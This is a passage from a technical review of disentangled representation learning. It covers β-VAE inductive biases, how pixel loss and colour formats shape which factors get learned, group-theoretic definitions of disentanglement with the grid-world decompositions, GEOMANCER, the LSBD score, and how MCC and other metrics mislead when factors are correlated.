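| Data | β-VAE | β-VAE with correlated noise | Plain autoencoder |
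|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Square, linear | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Square, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

Correlated noise removed the β-VAE's advantage over the plain autoencoder, as the explanation predicts, though scores varied widely between runs. On dSprites, the ordinary β-VAE's columns were much closer to orthogonal than those of the other two models, and its runs with the most nearly orthogonal columns tended to score highest.

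### Altering the pictures but not the factors

None of this explains why the orthogonal directions match a benchmark's listed factors. According to Zietlow and colleagues, they match on dSprites and Shapes3D because the listed factors happen to be close to the local principal components of the images.

If so, a small change to the pictures should be enough to stop a VAE from separating the factors. The noise covers only the neighbourhood of each picture, so the result depends on which direction has the most variance locally. Zietlow and colleagues made versions of both data sets with the same factors but slightly altered pictures, so that the directions of greatest local variance no longer matched the factors.

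Zietlow and colleagues report "drastic drops" in the scores of the leading VAE methods on altered images. A non-VAE method that learns from the order of images in time did as well as before, which shows that the altered images still contained the factors. This doesn't show that another method could find the factors from unordered images, since the time order is extra information.

### The distance between two pictures

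Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, looked at the other part of the training loss. Noise sometimes moves a code so far that the decoder draws a neighbouring picture instead of the right one. The cost of this mistake is the reconstruction loss between the two pictures, which Michlo and colleagues call their *perceived distance*. Training lowers the cost by giving similar codes to pictures that are a short distance apart. With the usual loss, the distance is the average squared difference over all $N$ pixel values:

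$$d(x, x') = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{p=1}^{N} (x_p - x'_p)^2.$$

They took sets of pictures that differ in a single factor and measured the distance between every pair. On the standard benchmarks, the distance mostly grew with the difference in the factor. This makes sense for a shape on a plain background, because a shape that has moved two pixels overlaps its old position more than one that has moved ten. A trained β-VAE reproduced these distances in its codes. On Cars3D, ordering the pictures by distance put some of them in the wrong order, which may explain why VAEs tend to score worse there.

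The average distances also suggest the order in which a VAE will learn the factors. On dSprites they were about 0.058 for vertical and 0.056 for horizontal position, 0.025 for scale, 0.021 for shape and 0.017 for orientation. Earlier experiments had found that a VAE learns the factors in this order as its codes become able to carry more information.

Michlo and colleagues describe VAEs as indifferent to rotation. Their explanation can be combined with that of Rolínek and colleagues, though the two seem to contradict each other. Perceived distances influence which pictures get similar codes, but a rotation leaves all distances between codes unchanged, so something else must select the axes, and independent noise can do that.

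To test their explanation, Michlo and colleagues built a data set called *XYSquares*. Every picture shows a red, a green and a blue square on a black background of 64 by 64 pixels. Each square is 8 pixels wide and has eight possible non-overlapping positions in each direction. This gives six factors and 262,144 pictures.

Most people would probably describe these pictures by the positions of the squares, but the pixel loss does not encourage a VAE to do so. Moving one square always changes 128 of the 12,288 pixel values, 64 at its old place and 64 at its new one. The distance between the two pictures is therefore 0.0104 whether the square moves to the next position, across the whole picture or diagonally. The loss still distinguishes the three squares from one another, since moving two of them doubles the distance. But it does not reflect how the 64 places for each square are arranged in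 rows and columns, so they are equivalent to 64 unrelated labels.

Michlo and colleagues tried several settings for a β-VAE and an Ada-GVAE, which also learns from pairs of images that share some factors. On XYSquares, even the best MIG and DCI-D scores were far below those on the usual benchmarks. Scores rose when the researchers reduced the spacing so that neighbouring positions overlapped.

They then went back to the original pictures and changed the loss instead, by adding a comparison of blurred images:

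$$L_{\text{new}}(x, \hat x) = L(x, \hat x) + \alpha\, L\bigl(\mathrm{blur}(x), \mathrm{blur}(\hat x)\bigr).$$

Here $\hat x$ is the reconstruction, and the blur replaces each pixel with an average over a 63-by-63-pixel window. Two blurred squares overlap even on opposite sides of the picture, and they overlap more the closer they are. Both scores improved substantially with this loss. The pictures and the listed factors had not changed, so the improvement came from the loss, which the researchers had designed with those factors in mind. They conclude that better results with current VAE methods will require this kind of supervision.

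### Red, green and blue, or hue

Michlo and colleagues also argue that researchers choose the ground-truth factors. As with the teapots in the first section, the makers of a data set can describe a colour by red, green and blue (RGB), by hue, saturation and brightness (HSV), or by name. They can also split one factor into two or merge two into one.

The same choice arises for the pixels. RGB and HSV files can store the same colours, but the distances between those colours differ. The table compares pure red with five other colours at full saturation and brightness. It adds up the squared differences over the three channels, each on a scale from 0 to 1. (The values follow from the definitions of the two formats.)

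| Colour | Squared distance from red in RGB | Squared distance from red in HSV |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 1 | 0.03 |
| Green | 2 | 0.11 |
| Cyan | 3 | 0.25 |
| Blue | 2 | 0.44 |
| Magenta | 1 | 0.69 |

In RGB, the distance from red grows as the hue moves toward cyan and then shrinks again, as it would on a circle. In HSV, it keeps growing, as it would along a line that starts at red and ends just before returning to it. A loss on HSV pixels therefore suits a single code for hue, but it places the two ends of the line far apart even though they look almost the same.

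In *SCAN*, Higgins, Sonnerat and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) wanted to connect words to the codes of a β-VAE trained on pictures of a simulated room. The wall, the floor and an object in the room could each have one of 16 colours, and the β-VAE had trouble separating these colour factors. The researchers suspected that it needs factors to change the pixels smoothly, whereas steps in hue that look smooth to people change RGB values unevenly. When they converted every frame to HSV before training, the β-VAE separated the colours well.

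It still made mistakes, such as drawing red floors in magenta. Higgins and colleagues speculate that this happened because the network had to fit the circle of hues onto a linear code. (Their loss compared features from a second network rather than raw pixels, so the table is only a rough guide to their case.)

The β-VAE trained without labels, but the researchers' idea of colour still influenced it through the file format. The researchers listed the colour of each surface as one factor, whereas the network used two codes, one for hue and one for brightness. MIG would probably penalise this split, but DCI-D would not.

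### Hue on a cone

Some methods for finding factors assume *local isometry*, meaning that equal steps in any factor change the picture by equal amounts once the units are fixed. The result by Nelson and colleagues in the last section uses an assumption of this kind. Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams showed in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (August 2026) that the assumption fails even for a coloured object on a black background.

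Suppose a program picks an object's hue and its size $s$ independently. Changing the hue alters every pixel of the object, so the number of altered pixels grows with the object's area, as $s^2$. A small change in size alters only a thin band at the edge, so the number grows with the perimeter, as $s$. The Euclidean distance between two images grows with the square root of the number of altered pixels, so a small step in hue moves the image a distance proportional to $s$, and a small step in size moves it a distance proportional to $\sqrt s$.

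The ratio of hue's effect to size's effect grows as $\sqrt s$, so it rises by 41% when the size $s$ doubles. Rescaling hue alone cannot remove this growth, because the effect of hue depends on size. In rendered pictures, the effect of a step in size grew roughly as $s^{0.56}$, close to the predicted $s^{0.5}$.

Hue is also circular, so any code that places it on a line has to cut the circle somewhere. Gupta and colleagues therefore propose *FactoMap*, which arranges 800 prototype pictures on a 40 by 20 lattice. A picture's code is the site of the closest prototype in pixel distance. During training, each picture shifts its closest prototype towards itself and shifts the prototypes at nearby sites by less, so neighbouring sites end up with similar pictures.

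The researchers chose the shape of the lattice in advance. They tried a flat grid, a cylinder on which one direction wraps around, and a cone without its tip, on which the circles of hue grow with the size of the object. They used 100,000 pictures from a new data set, *FactoShapes*, that varied only in hue and size. The cone separated the two factors best. On the flat grid, neither factor followed an axis of the lattice.

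Gupta and colleagues also measured how much the best single code reduces uncertainty about each factor. For hue, the reduction was 89% with FactoMap and 67% with a β-VAE. For size, the β-VAE did better, with 87% against FactoMap's 78%. The β-VAE had split hue over two codes, and varying either one covered only part of the colour wheel.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the definition of disentanglement. Representing a circle without cutting it takes at least two continuous codes, such as the sine and cosine used for the angles in the first section. If each code must depend on at most one factor, hue can be split across several codes. The β-VAE did well by that standard, with a modularity score above 0.9 at five of the seven regularisation strengths.

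The comparison also favoured FactoMap, because its lattice already encoded that one factor is circular and grows with the other. The experiments covered only two factors at a time, and Gupta and colleagues leave larger numbers to future work. FactoMap also relies on pixel distance, so it would probably fail on XYSquares too.

Their tests also point to a flaw in the factor list for dSprites. An ellipse looks the same after half a turn and a square after a quarter turn, but the list treats these as different orientations, which no encoder can tell apart from the image. The β-VAE they trained on dSprites had a compactness score of up to 0.88 when averaged over all five factors, which hid the fact that none of its codes tracked orientation when only scale and orientation varied.

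### What a high score is evidence of

A high score on these benchmarks may therefore mainly show that a loss agrees with a labelling convention. Scores fall when the altered pictures and XYSquares break this agreement without changing the listed factors, and rise again when the blurred loss restores it. This is fairly strong evidence, because the researchers could change the pictures or the loss while keeping the rest fixed. But they designed the data to make VAEs fail, so the results don't show how often the loss and the labels disagree in ordinary data.

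Simon and colleagues have a more favourable interpretation. They present their theorem as part of the reason why VAEs often succeed on synthetic data, which can satisfy its assumptions directly. This is compatible with the experiments above, since the makers of these benchmarks may have listed quantities that affect the pixels in nearly orthogonal ways. Simon and colleagues can call such a list correct because they treat orthogonality as part of what it means to be a factor, whereas Michlo and colleagues regard the match as an accident of the data and the loss.

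One can also defend VAEs without claiming that the listed factors are canonical. If their inductive bias led them to learn human categories from natural images, people could use the resulting codes to search or edit photographs, even though the theorem would still hold. This is a good reply, but it depends on how VAEs behave on real images, and there is little evidence about that.

The effect of independent noise seems to carry over to data sets that have no list of generating factors. Rolínek and colleagues trained VAEs and plain autoencoders on scanned digits and on pictures of clothing, and found that the columns of the decoder's Jacobian were more nearly orthogonal in the VAEs. Without a list of factors to compare against, the result doesn't show that the latent directions mean anything to people.

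In SmallNORB, which consists of photographs of toys, changing the lighting produces an average pixel distance of 0.053, while changing the kind of toy produces only 0.011, though people usually care more about the kind of toy. Michlo and colleagues also cite 2019 work by Gondal and colleagues, which found that representations learned on synthetic pictures often transfer poorly to real ones.

Higgins and colleagues tried SCAN on CelebA, the celebrity photographs from the last section, using labels for 40 attributes. The β-VAE learned its codes without the labels, and a second network then connected the labels to the codes. This worked for many attributes. "Pale skin", for example, became a continuous scale of skin tones, although the labels were only yes or no. But the β-VAE's codes did not capture sideburns.

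Some of the labels were a poor standard. One of the 40 attributes was "attractive", which the trained model associated with young white women. A benchmark that included it among the ground-truth factors would score a network higher for reproducing the labellers' taste.

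## A grid world and rotations in three dimensions

If the makers of a benchmark simply choose its factors, a definition of disentanglement needs a better source for them. In 2018, Higgins and colleagues proposed looking at the changes a world allows rather than at how its states are distributed. They took the idea from physics, where the study of symmetries (transformations that leave some property unchanged) has led to the discovery of new particles. On this view, an object's position and colour are separate factors because each can change without the other, whether or not the two are statistically independent in a given set of pictures.

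### Groups, actions and blocks of codes

Their main example is a single object on a grid with $N$ columns and $N$ rows. The object can step up, down, left or right, and if it leaves the grid on one side, it reappears on the opposite side. Its colour can also step around a circle of $N$ hues.

A *group* is a set of transformations in which applying any two in sequence gives a transformation also in the set, one transformation does nothing, and each can be undone by one in the set. The horizontal steps form a *cyclic group*, because $N$ steps to the right bring the object back to where it started. The *action* of a group specifies what each transformation does to each state.

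The *direct product* $G_1 \times G_2$ combines two groups into one. Its elements are pairs of transformations, one from each group. The two transformations don't affect each other, so they can be applied in either order. The group of the grid world is $G_x \times G_y \times G_c$, with one factor each for columns, rows and colours.

Let $h$ map states of the world to codes. Higgins and colleagues call the representation disentangled *with respect to the decomposition* $G = G_1 \times \dots \times G_n$ if it meets three conditions.

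1. The group acts on the codes as well as on the world.
2. The two actions match: $h(t \cdot w) = t \cdot h(w)$ for every transformation $t$ and state $w$. Changing the world and then encoding it gives the same codes as encoding it first and then changing the codes.
3. The codes split into blocks $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$, and the transformations in $G_i$ change only $Z_i$.

A block may contain several codes, and its axes may point in any direction. The representation is *linearly* disentangled if every transformation also acts on the codes as a matrix.

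Higgins and colleagues trained a variant of β-VAE on pictures of the grid world, and it learned roughly one code each for column, row and colour. This representation nearly meets the definition, but it isn't linear, and it loses the wrapping because it places the two ends of the grid far apart. A linear version puts each factor on a circle, representing column $x$ as $e^{2\pi i x/N}$, so that a step to the right is a rotation by $360°/N$. This version needs two real numbers per factor, and MIG would score it badly for the same reason as the sine and cosine codes in the first section.

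### Fifteen ways to split the same group

The definition requires a decomposition, and a group can have many. Take a single row with five columns and five hues, and number both from 0 to 4. Let $a$ be "move one step right" and $b$ "change hue by one step". Together they generate all 25 transformations $a^i b^j$.

Let $d = ab$ be "move while changing hue". Since $a^i b^j = a^{i-j} d^j$, the transformations $a$ and $d$ generate the same 25 transformations as $a$ and $b$. Repeating $a$ never changes the hue, while repeating $d$ keeps the hue different from the original until the object returns to its starting state, so the two cycles share only the transformation that does nothing. The group is therefore the direct product of "move" and "move while changing hue", as well as of "move" and "change hue".

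The codes that suit the new decomposition are the column minus the hue (wrapping around at 5) and the hue:

| | Column; hue | Column minus hue; hue |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2; 1 | 1; 1 |
| After "move" | 3; 1 | 2; 1 |
| After "change hue" | 2; 2 | 0; 2 |
| After "move while changing hue" | 3; 2 | 1; 2 |

"Move" and "change hue" each alter one number in the left column of codes, while "move" and "move while changing hue" each alter one number in the right column. Neither pair of codes loses information. If all 25 states are equally common, the two codes in each pair are also independent and uniformly distributed, so statistics can't distinguish the pairs. Scored against column and hue, the right-hand codes get a MIG of 0.5, because neither code alone carries any information about the column. The left-hand codes also get 0.5 if the right-hand codes are used as the factors.

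In total, there are 15 ways to split the group in two, because the 24 transformations other than the identity form six five-step cycles, and any two of these cycles generate the group. For the full grid, with five columns, five rows and five hues, the same kind of count gives 3,875 ways to split the group into three five-step cycles.

A single factor can split as well. Suppose there are six hues. Three steps at once jump to the opposite hue and form a two-step cycle, while two steps at once form a three-step cycle. Together they generate all six hue changes, and the matching codes are these:

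| | Red | Yellow | Green | Cyan | Blue | Magenta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only with jumps of three | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Changes only with jumps of two | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The top code separates red, green and blue from the mixtures of two of them, and the bottom code identifies a pair of opposite hues. This might be useful to someone who mixes coloured light.

Higgins and colleagues also mention such splits, but their example is a four-step cycle, which does not split. In a product of two two-step cycles, applying any transformation twice returns to the start, but a single step around a four-step cycle must be applied four times. A cycle splits only if its length is a product of two numbers greater than 1 with no common factor, such as $6 = 2 \times 3$.

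They accept finer or coarser splits, such as treating the whole position as a single block, because a later task can use whichever blocks it needs. But they object to splits that mix position with colour.

### Turning an object in space

Rotations about the three axes are not independent factors for an object that can turn freely in space, because the order of the turns affects the result. Suppose an arrow points straight up, in the direction $(0, 0, 1)$. A quarter turn about the $x$ axis sends $(x, y, z)$ to $(x, -z, y)$, and a quarter turn about the $y$ axis sends it to $(z, y, -x)$. After both turns, the arrow points in the direction $(0, -1, 0)$ if the turn about $x$ came first, and $(1, 0, 0)$ if the turn about $y$ came first.

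In a direct product, the order of transformations from different factors never matters, so rotations about the three axes can't be the factors, because changing their order can change the result. No other split works either, because the group of rotations in three dimensions, SO(3), is not a direct product of smaller groups. The disentangled representation is therefore a single block with several codes, such as the nine entries of a rotation matrix. Colour can still have its own block, since an object can be recoloured and rotated in either order with the same result.

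A benchmark that lists three angles and expects one code for each would give this block a low score. The definition rules out that list because rotations in three dimensions do not commute, which anyone can check by turning a book. This is a much better reason to reject a list of factors than a preference for one colour format over another. But it does not apply in the grid world, where all transformations commute and all 15 decompositions satisfy the definition.

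### What makes a decomposition natural

Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that the useful decomposition often can't be identified from an abstract group alone. They assume a *natural* decomposition, in which position and colour are separate, and suggest that an agent can find it by acting and observing what stays the same. For example, gravity could help it tell vertical from horizontal movement. They leave to future work how an agent would do this in general.

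Acting in the five-column world is not enough to single out one decomposition. If an agent tries every transformation in every state and records the results, its record fits all 15 decompositions, because they all describe the same group acting on the same states. The number of things a transformation changes depends on the code. In the codes on the right of the first table, $d$ changes one thing and $b$ changes two, although the reverse may seem obvious.

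A less uniform world gives the agent more information about which codes to use. If a wall stands between two of the columns, whether a move succeeds depends only on the column, so the agent has a reason to give the column its own code. The agent can't learn from the wall whether the other code should be the hue or the hue minus the column, but it could learn this from a predator that attacks only red objects. Gravity similarly helps the agent separate vertical from sideways movement, because lifting takes much more effort than sliding sideways.

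This supports the idea that real environments favour some decompositions. But walls, predators and gravity all break the symmetry of the empty grid, so the evidence for the natural decomposition comes from outside the symmetry group, and the definition does not include it.

### Learning from transitions

Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, prove that still pictures can't reveal how a group acts. If a world has three hues, a step may lead from red to green to blue or from red to blue to green. Both worlds produce the same pictures, and only a *transition*, which consists of a picture, an action and the next picture, distinguishes them. (Their formula counts every ordering of the hues as a separate world. Three hues have six orderings but only two cyclic orders, so the count is too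 high, though the conclusion stands.)

In the hue example, an encoder that gives hue its own code is disentangled in both worlds, and only the rule for updating the code differs. The five-column world is a stronger example. One version has controls for "move" and "change hue", and another has controls for "move" and "move while changing hue". Both versions have the same 25 pictures, but different codes match their controls.

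Caselles-Dupré and colleagues tested their approach on a disc that moves over a plane whose edges wrap around. They wanted a linear representation, which needs at least four numbers here. With only one number per direction, each step would multiply that number by a fixed real factor, and $N$ steps would have to return it to its starting value. Only the factors 1 and −1 allow this, so the code could distinguish at most two positions in each direction.

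Their *Forward-VAE* learns a 4-by-4 matrix for each of the four moves, along with an encoder. In addition to the usual VAE loss, it minimises the error in predicting the next codes from the current ones:

$$L_{\text{forward}} = \lVert A(\text{move})\, c_t - c_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

After training on 15,000 transitions, the matrices matched the ideal rotations almost exactly. However, the researchers had fixed most of the entries beforehand. In the matrices for horizontal moves, only a 2-by-2 block could change, and the fixed entries kept the other two codes unchanged. The network therefore had to learn how far each move rotates its block, but not which codes belong together.

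When the network learned all the entries, the representation was still linear, but its codes mixed the horizontal and vertical positions. One possible explanation is that the codes $c$ became $Mc$ for some invertible matrix $M$, which predicts just as well if $A$ becomes $MAM^{-1}$. That would still count as disentangled, since blocks need not line up with individual codes. Another possible explanation is that the network put the column on one circle and the column plus the row on another. Those codes are also linear, but they suit a different decomposition. The reported result doesn't show which happened.

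*Homomorphism Autoencoder* (2022) starts from the same difficulty, that an agent observes the effect of its action but not how that action breaks down into components. It therefore looks for further inductive biases that push the matrices towards block form.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also point out limits to using groups. Eating an item may be irreversible, in which case it cannot belong to a group, and an obstacle breaks the symmetry of the plane wherever the disc is near it. *Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries* (2026) addresses such obstacles with groupoids, in which two transformations combine only if the second starts where the first ends.

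### What curvature can and cannot separate

In *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion*, Pfau, Higgins and colleagues (2020) asked whether geometry could reveal the decomposition without any record of actions. Suppose someone carries an arrow from the north pole of a sphere to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back to the pole, without ever twisting it. The arrow returns turned by 90°. On a flat surface, it would return unchanged.

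The effect of such loops on arrows is called *holonomy*. All the pictures of an object whose pose and lighting vary separately form a space. If distances in this space combine pose and lighting without mixing them, a loop can turn pose directions only into other pose directions, and lighting directions only into other lighting directions. Georges de Rham proved the converse in 1952. If some set of directions at one point never mixes with the perpendicular directions around any loop, the whole space is a product of two smaller ones. The theorem requires that every loop can shrink to a point and that every straightest path can be followed forever.

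Nobody can try every loop, so the algorithm, called GEOMANCER, uses a random walk instead.

1. It connects each data point to its nearest neighbours and fits a flat patch to them with PCA.
2. For each pair of neighbours, it finds the rotation that best aligns one patch with the other.
3. It places a matrix at every point and lets the matrices spread through the network like heat, rotating them at each step. A matrix that picks out the directions of one factor stays the same, so the algorithm looks for patterns that hardly change.
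4. It sorts the directions at each point into groups according to these patterns. A gap in the rates of change indicates the number of factors.

Pfau and colleagues prove that the patterns in step 3 exist for any product of spaces. On artificial data, GEOMANCER correctly separated up to five factors, including spheres and rotation groups. Pfau and colleagues then rendered two standard 3D models, a bunny and a dragon, in all orientations and with light from all directions. The table gives the average angle between the true directions and those that GEOMANCER found, so 0 is a perfect score.

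| Input | Bunny | Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| True pose and lighting | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| The same, each coordinate rescaled at random | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| The same, after a random linear map | 1.42 | 1.26 |
| Coordinates built from the true nearest neighbours | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Pixels | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| Codes of a β-VAE | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Chance | 1.26 | 1.26 |

With pixels or β-VAE codes, the algorithm did no better than chance. It needs the true *metric*, the rule that gives the distance between nearby states. Even a random linear map of the true coordinates destroys the result, since it mixes pose and lighting in every distance. (Rescaling single coordinates does not mix them, so the errors in that row probably come from estimating a distorted shape with limited data. They also varied a great deal between runs.)

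Pfau and colleagues conclude that they have reduced unsupervised disentangling to learning the right metric. Pixel distance is often a poor substitute for that metric, as the last section showed.

The method also requires holonomy in every factor, which rules out the grid world. A smooth version of the wrapping grid is flat, so an arrow carried around any loop returns unchanged. Because no direction mixes with another, the theorem gives no reason to prefer rows and columns to diagonals, or "change hue" to "move while changing hue". Geometry can separate free rotation from lighting, but it can't single out one of the 15 decompositions.

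### A score for linear symmetry-based disentanglement

Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, turned the linear definition into a score, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{LSBD}}$. They assume that a known transformation $t_n$ of one base picture produced each picture $n$. Let $c_n$ be its codes and $\rho(t)$ the matrix by which $t$ should act on them. If the representation is right, undoing each transformation brings all the codes back to the same point. The score measures how far they scatter instead:

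$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl\lVert \rho(t_n)^{-1} c_n - M \bigr\rVert^2, \qquad M = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho(t_n)^{-1} c_n.$$

A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. For example, an object might have four orientations, a quarter turn apart. If the codes are the cosine and sine of the angle, undoing the rotations brings all four to $(1, 0)$, and the score is 0. If a single code has the values −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, even the best choice of rotation leaves 60% of the original spread.

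The matrices $\rho(t)$ are usually unknown, so the full definition uses the best ones that respect the decomposition. In practice, Tonnaer and colleagues treat one subgroup at a time. They subtract from each code vector its average over that subgroup, which removes the other subgroups' contribution, and keep the two main directions of what remains. They then try rotations at different whole-number speeds, keep the speed that gives the least scatter, and average the results over the subgroups. This version covers only factors that behave like rotations in a plane.

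They tested it on pictures with two cyclic factors each, such as the rotation and hue of an arrow, and on objects photographed or rendered from all sides. None of the ordinary VAE methods scored well. Methods that learned from known transformations could do much better, and their own method needed only a few labelled pairs or some recorded paths. Good $\mathcal{D}_{\text{LSBD}}$ scores often went with good scores on other measures, including DCI-D, but MIG stayed low because representing a cycle takes two codes. They left out the standard benchmarks because those have no clear group structure.

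To compute the score, someone must supply the group, its decomposition into subgroups and the transformation behind each picture. The list of subgroups replaces the list of factors. In the five-column world, an encoder that puts column and hue on two circles scores a perfect 0 if the stated decomposition is "move" and "change hue". If the decomposition is instead "move" and "move while changing hue", undoing the moves leaves the column codes as scattered as before, and that part of the score is as bad as it can be.

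### Attempts to learn the decomposition

Many methods assume part of the structure they are meant to learn. *Towards Building A Group-based Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement Framework* (2021) needs no labelled actions but assumes that the group is a product of cyclic groups, which excludes free rotation. In *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025), the designer specifies which codes each action must leave unchanged. *MIRROR* (2026) learns from recorded robot data how symmetries transform camera images and the robot's actions, but it fixes in advance the matrices by which the group acts on the codes.

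*Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025) trains a network to jointly learn which part of the code a transformation affects and how it changes that part. This separates what changes from what stays the same, which is easier than dividing the changes among several factors.

Dang-Nhu, Annabi and Argentieri (2026) make the most direct attempt in *Disentangled Representation Learning through Unsupervised Symmetry Group Discovery*. Their agent explores its environment without supervision and works out the group structure of its own actions. They prove that the true decomposition is identifiable under what they call minimal assumptions, and derive one algorithm for finding it and another for learning a matching representation.

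A theorem of this kind has to use more than the group, since the five-column world has 15 decompositions of a single group. The agent's set of actions is an obvious source of the extra information. If a robot has one button for "move" and another for "change hue", there is a reason to code column and hue. If the second button does both, there is an equally good reason to code the column minus the hue. Two robots with these different buttons could represent all the same facts about the grid and still divide it into different factors.

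## A resistor circuit and the conditions under which scores mislead

An electrical circuit can also have more than one set of controls. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a resistor with four measurable quantities: its temperature $T$, its resistance $R$, the current $I$ through it and the voltage $V$ across it. Two laws connect them:

$$R = R_0(1 + \alpha T), \qquad V = IR,$$

where $R_0$ is the resistance at zero degrees and $\alpha$ sets how quickly it grows with temperature. Suppose $R_0$ is 100 ohms and $\alpha$ is 0.004 per degree Celsius. At 50 °C the resistance is then 120 ohms, and a current of 20 milliamperes goes with a voltage of 2.4 volts. Once the temperature and the current are fixed, nothing is left to choose.

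The *effective dimensionality* of a list of factors is the number of them that can vary independently. For these four quantities it is two. Any pair determines the other two quantities, except temperature and resistance, which determine only each other.

A list of all four quantities is valid because each is a real property that an instrument can measure. A list of only temperature and current is also valid because they determine the other two. Someone with an adjustable current supply might find that pair natural, while someone who connects the resistor to a battery fixes the voltage instead and sees the current drop as the resistor warms up. A complete record of the experiment would show which quantity the person controlled, but the same two laws hold in both cases. The five usable pairs all give the same number of factors, but each pair gives a different set.

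The scores depend on which list goes in. Suppose the temperature is spread evenly between 0 and 50 °C and the current, independently, between 10 and 30 milliamperes. Each encoder in the table outputs two of the quantities exactly. (The numbers follow from the definitions. MCC averages over the pairs it forms, and R² gives every listed factor equal weight.)

| Codes | MCC, list of $T$ and $I$ | MCC, list of all four | R², list of all four |
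|---|---|---|---|
| $T$, $I$ | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| $I$, $V$ | 0.59 | 1 | 0.96 |
| $T$, $R$ | 0.50 | 1 | 0.51 |

Current and voltage together fully describe the circuit, but their MCC with the short list is only 0.59. The long list corrects this, but it also gives a perfect score to the encoder in the bottom row, which has no information about the current.

The long list can lower the scores of even an encoder that outputs all four quantities exactly. The codes for temperature and resistance are interchangeable, so the gap that MIG measures is zero for both factors, and MIG can't exceed 0.5. If the predictors in DCI-D rely on the two codes equally, DCI-D is 0.75.

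### Encoders built by hand

The circuit is only an illustration. In their experiments, Joshi and colleagues draw factor values from a known distribution and turn them into codes with a formula. They use no images and train no network, so they know in advance which encoders deserve a high score, and poor training can't explain a wrong one. Carbonneau and colleagues had already used this approach, arguing that nobody knows the exact relation between factors and codes in a learned representation, but they tested only independent factors. Joshi and colleagues add correlated factors and factors that are functions of others, as in the circuit.

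They ask for four properties.

1. The score depends only on the encoder and not on how strongly the factors are correlated.
2. The score is 1 if the encoder recovers all the independently varying factors, even with fewer codes than listed factors, and below 1 if it misses one.
3. Extra codes don't change the score, as long as the encoder identifies the same factors up to the same class of transformations.
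4. Codes that have nothing to do with the factors score about 0, however many codes or samples there are.

No score has all four:

| | Correlated factors | Dropped factors | Surplus codes | Random codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| DCI-D | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| MIG | No | No | No | Partly |
| MCC | No | No | No | No |

They also tested T-MEX, a newer score from *The third pillar of causal analysis* (2025), which checks whether each code responds only to the factors a stated model assigns to it. Correlation hardly changed its result for a perfect encoder, but T-MEX failed on encoders that dropped factors or had surplus codes.

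MCC performs worst, although it was the most common score in the papers that Joshi and colleagues reviewed. They still consider MCC reliable, along with DCI-D and R², when the factors are independent and there are as many codes as factors, so published MCC scores are not all wrong. Li and colleagues, for example, report MCC only for their theorem about single factors, which assumes independence.

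### Correlated factors

The trouble that correlation causes for MCC is easy to derive with two factors. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and let the encoder rotate them by an angle $\theta$:

$$c_1 = \cos\theta\, z_1 + \sin\theta\, z_2, \qquad c_2 = -\sin\theta\, z_1 + \cos\theta\, z_2.$$

The covariance of $c_1$ with $z_1$ is $\cos\theta + \rho\sin\theta$, and the variance of $c_1$ is $1 + \rho\sin 2\theta$. Working out $c_2$ in the same way gives

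$$\mathrm{corr}(z_1, c_1) = \frac{\cos\theta + \rho\sin\theta}{\sqrt{1 + \rho\sin 2\theta}}, \qquad \mathrm{corr}(z_2, c_2) = \frac{\cos\theta - \rho\sin\theta}{\sqrt{1 - \rho\sin 2\theta}}.$$

For angles up to 45°, no other pairing of codes and factors does better, so MCC is the average of these two numbers:

| Rotation | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ | $\rho = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
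| 30° | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 40° | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The encoder is the same along each row. At 30° it mixes the factors equally at every correlation, but its MCC rises from 0.87 at a correlation of 0 to 0.99 at a correlation of 0.99. Most readers would take an MCC of 0.99 for near-perfect recovery.

When $\rho$ is close to 1, the two factors are almost the same quantity, so a code that keeps any of that shared quantity correlates strongly with both. The second code of the 30° rotation, $-0.50 z_1 + 0.87 z_2$, keeps some of it. At 45° the second code is proportional to $z_2 - z_1$, so the shared part cancels. The small discrepancy that remains hardly correlates with either factor, and MCC therefore falls towards 0.5.

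This exception matters for Proposition 1 of Joshi and colleagues, which states that the MCC of a linearly entangled encoder approaches 1 as the correlation approaches 1 or −1. Their derivation uses the codes $z_1 + \varepsilon z_2$ and $\varepsilon z_1 + z_2$, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, and a third factor that the encoder recovers perfectly. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, MCC rises from 0.93 at $\rho = 0$ to 0.99 at $\rho = 0.9$. Neither code is a difference, so nothing cancels and the result is correct for these codes.

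But Joshi and colleagues state the proposition for any invertible linear mixture, which includes a 45° rotation. For the limit $\rho \to 1$, the proposition must also require that no code's weights add up to zero, and for $\rho \to -1$, that no code weights the two factors equally. They do notice that MCC collapses when both codes are the same sum $z_1 + z_2$, but they describe the collapse as specific to that degenerate case. MCC also falls for the rotation, which loses no information. Random mixtures almost never cancel exactly, which is presumably why the rise shows up so clearly in their experiments. The 40° row shows that a near-cancellation can delay the rise until the correlation is very high.

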